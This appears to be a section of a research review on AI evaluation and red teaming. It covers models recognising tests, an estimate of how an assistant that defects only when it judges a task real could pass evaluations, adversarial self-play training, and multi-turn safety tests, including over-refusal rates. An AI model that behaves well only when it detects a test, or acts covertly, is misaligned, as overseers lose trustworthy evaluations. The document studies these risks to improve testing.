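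The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real record. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect recognition would give 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. On some benchmarks, an average of more than 83 per cent of three leading models' answers pointed to a test.

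We can roughly estimate what such scores would mean in the evaluation game. Suppose the assistant's evidence for real use follows one bell curve in tests and another of equal width in real tasks, and that it defects only when the evidence exceeds a threshold. If c is zero and there are again 1,000 tests, the best threshold gives the following results.

| AUROC | Chance of passing | Defections after release |
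|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (guessing) | 37% | 10 |
| 0.76 | about 50% | about 140 |
| 0.89 | about 57% | about 640 |

Imperfect recognition of tests helps the assistant so much because it can wait for the few real tasks that look least like tests. The results depend heavily on the ends of the two curves, and the AUROC gives little information about those. They also assume that the assistant knows how well it can recognise tests and uses this ability without being prompted.

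Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit on what models would notice without being asked. The models they tested also read finished records, while a system in use has to decide partway through a task. For records of real use, which model produced the record explained 11 per cent of the variation in scores. The public records in the collection may also differ from a company's traffic.

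Models may distinguish tests from real use even when nobody asks them to. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found that a simple classifier could use it to separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 for each model. This shows that the information is present in the models' internal activity, though the models may not use it.

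More realistic tests would be harder for models to recognize, but the task itself can reveal that it is a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the risks evaluators study arise only in high-stakes work that models probably do not yet do. A well-informed model given such work could reasonably suspect a test, however realistic the details. A company could instead restrict real use to tasks that resemble the tests, but this would make the system less useful.

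### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A system can behave like the misaligned assistant only if it acts on its recognition that it is being tested. The evidence that models do this is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which models that mentioned being in a test often behaved more safely. This correlation may not be causal, since the same scenarios could prompt both suspicion and caution.

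Experiments that change a model's reasoning provide better evidence. In one study, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. In another, similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of reasoning models with publicly downloadable weights. A third study altered models' internal activity, and the size and direction of the effects varied by model.

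Even a clear effect would not show that a model was planning for its release. A model might behave better in apparent tests because its training rewarded good behaviour in similar situations. In the evaluation game, the company's tests overstate how well the system will behave in use under either explanation. But if the company ran more tests that the system could not recognise, a planner would defect less often, while a system following a habit would not.

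### Training attackers and defenders together

In red teaming, the language model is the defender. Its developer can train a second player to attack it and let each improve in response to the other. Researchers disagree about whether this should be a zero-sum game.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, argue that it should. In their method, Self-RedTeam, a single model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request, the defender answers it, and a separate model judges the result. In the theoretical version of the game, the judge scores the exchange between −1 and 1. The defender tries to raise the score, and the attacker tries to lower it.

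Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender gives a safe answer to every request, assuming that a plain refusal scores zero. The defender can always refuse and score zero, so the value of the game is at least zero. If any request led to a score below that value, the attacker would switch to it, so no request scores below zero. This is the minimax guarantee again. If training reached such an equilibrium, an attacker would gain nothing by planning across separate exchanges.

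The guarantee depends on the judge correctly identifying what is safe. For requests the attacker does not use in equilibrium, it covers only the average score. A defender that scored 1 on nine out of ten answers to such a request and −1 on the rest would average 0.8, even though one answer in ten was harmful.

The game that Liu and colleagues use in training also differs from the one in the theorem. It adds rewards for correct formatting and, for the attacker, for keeping the original intent of a request, so the payoffs no longer add up to zero. Across five models, the attacks were 17.8 per cent more varied than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. For models that had already received safety training, the method reduced the success rate of attacks by 95 per cent in the best case among 14 benchmarks.

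Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object that a zero-sum game gives the attacker the wrong incentive. An attacker rewarded for every bad answer can succeed by confusing the defender into producing gibberish. Their method, AdvGame, instead rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or avoids answering a harmless one. It also uses separate models for attacker and defender, since a model that is good at producing harmful requests may be unsafe as a defender.

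The table compares the methods on two small models. It gives the percentage of attacks from a standard collection that succeeded and the percentage of harmless requests from another collection that the model answered. The main version of AdvGame learns from a judge that compares pairs of answers. The other version learns from scores, as Self-RedTeam does.

| | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame, comparisons | AdvGame, scores |
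|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: successful attacks | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| Qwen: harmless requests answered | 100 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 93.6 |
| Llama: successful attacks | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 | 1.7 |
| Llama: harmless requests answered | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 | 45.6 |

The main version resisted these attacks much better than Self-RedTeam, but answered slightly fewer of the harmless requests. On Qwen, one automated attacker that adapted to the model succeeded 7.2 per cent of the time against the main version, 37.2 per cent against Self-RedTeam and 45.0 per cent against the original model.

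The main version changes several things at once, so these results do not show that the zero-sum payoffs caused the difference. The closest comparison is the version that learns from scores, which according to Paulus and colleagues differs from Self-RedTeam mainly in its payoffs and its use of separate models. On Qwen, it reduced successful attacks only from 16.8 to 14.9 per cent in this collection, but from 41.1 to 22.3 per cent in another. On Llama, it stopped nearly all attacks, but the model refused more than half of the harmless requests. The judge's comparisons may therefore matter as much as the payoffs.

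The attacker's payoff matters in practice because it determines which requests the defender practises on, and a real model cannot practise on every possible request. In theory, the payoff should hardly matter to the finished defender. Paulus and colleagues observe that the defender sees each request before answering, so its best answer does not depend on the attacker's strategy. The zero-sum version prepares the defender for an opponent who wants any kind of failure. AdvGame concentrates on the failures its designers consider important, so its defender may be less prepared for an attacker who wants gibberish responses.

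Neither method trains an attacker to plan across rounds. Each exchange is one request and one answer, and the attacker's reward depends only on that exchange. An attacker that held back a strong attack to delay the defender's fix would get less reward in the current round and no credit later for waiting.

### An opponent that learns from profit

In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) used a program to search for instructions that increased an attacking model's profit in four economic games: bargaining, an auction, a trade and the funding of a public project. Profit was the only feedback used in the search, and the target model did not change during it.

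In the bargaining game, two players divided 100 units, and each had costs of 30. Any agreement left a combined profit of 40, and without one both got zero. Before the search, the attacker earned 20 to 22 on average against each of six target models. Afterwards it earned between 39 and 65, an increase of 18.85 to 44.50. Its average profit exceeded 40 against five of the six, so those targets lost money on average even though they could have refused to deal.

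Both players can gain from an agreement, so the game isn't zero-sum. But the target could have avoided every loss by refusing any share below 30, a guarantee much like that of a minimax strategy. The attacker profited because the target departed from this rule. The attacker gained by finding a good reply to a fixed opponent, as when the intruder learns that the guard tosses a coin. The search compared average profits over complete episodes of up to ten turns, so it could reward planning within an episode, but the experiment does not show how much of the profit came from planning.

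Wang and colleagues then asked each target model to summarise its costliest mistakes as a short list of rules, and added those rules to the model's instructions. In three of the games, the targets went from an average loss to an average profit. In the auction, the most extreme losses disappeared. This comparison used the same attacker whose successes had produced the rules, so it shows that the repairs worked against known behaviour. In preliminary trials with attackers that had searched again, most of the repaired targets still did well, but a minority needed further rounds of repair. Each condition had only 20 episodes.

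### Short and extended tests

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) directly compares short and extended tests. The study tested 13 language models that could use tools, such as databases and messaging systems, in simulated workplaces. A second model played the user, sometimes with a harmful aim, and the conversations averaged 14.7 turns. Asif and colleagues counted how often the tested model carried out a prohibited action.

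| Length of test | Unsafe outcomes, average of 13 models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 turn | 6% | 0–18% |
| 4 turns | 12% | 1–35% |
| 8 turns | 17% | 1–47% |
| Full length | 22% | 2–58% |

One-turn tests thus missed nearly three-quarters of the unsafe outcomes that appeared at full length. A longer conversation also gives the model more chances to fail, so this gap alone does not show that patience helps the tester. A model with a 5 per cent failure rate in one turn would reach 53 per cent over 14.7 turns if every later turn carried the same risk, but the tested model that started at 5 per cent reached only 22 per cent.

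Asif and colleagues came closer to measuring the value of a long-horizon strategy when they repeated the tests with a user model that could not see the tested model's previous answer. The average rate of unsafe outcomes was 12 per cent, compared with 22 per cent when the user model could react. Reacting raised the rate for every tested model, by a factor of 1.6 to 4. The largest factor comes from a rise from 1 to 4 per cent, so a few cases could change it considerably.

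A tester who reacts to the last answer may be choosing the best request for the current turn without planning further ahead. Distinguishing this from long-term planning would require comparing a tester who maximises the chance of success on each turn with one who maximises it over the whole conversation, as Anderson and colleagues did for tennis serves. BLINDSPOT does not include this comparison.

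Repeating the same test also uncovers more failures. For the model with the lowest overall rate of unsafe outcomes, the share of cases with at least one failure rose from 3 per cent after one attempt to 8 per cent after five. For another model, it rose from 23 to 42 per cent. If every case had the same risk of failure on each attempt, and attempts were independent, the shares after five attempts would have been 14 and 73 per cent. Failures therefore seem to cluster in certain cases, so testing a wider range of cases may reveal more than repeating the same ones.

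Asif and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They report that in one sample of just 16 conversations, no unsafe outcomes occurred in the first four turns, and only half of them had occurred by the eleventh. This pattern fits poorly with their other results, in which most models sometimes failed in a single turn.

The study also shows why counting successful attacks is not enough to judge a defender. Claude Opus 4.6 had unsafe outcomes in 4 per cent of the harmful cases but completed only 74 per cent of closely matched legitimate tasks. Llama-3.3-70B had unsafe outcomes in 7 per cent and completed 98 per cent. Which model did better depends on how much worse a harmful action is than an unnecessary refusal, and on how often each kind of request occurs.
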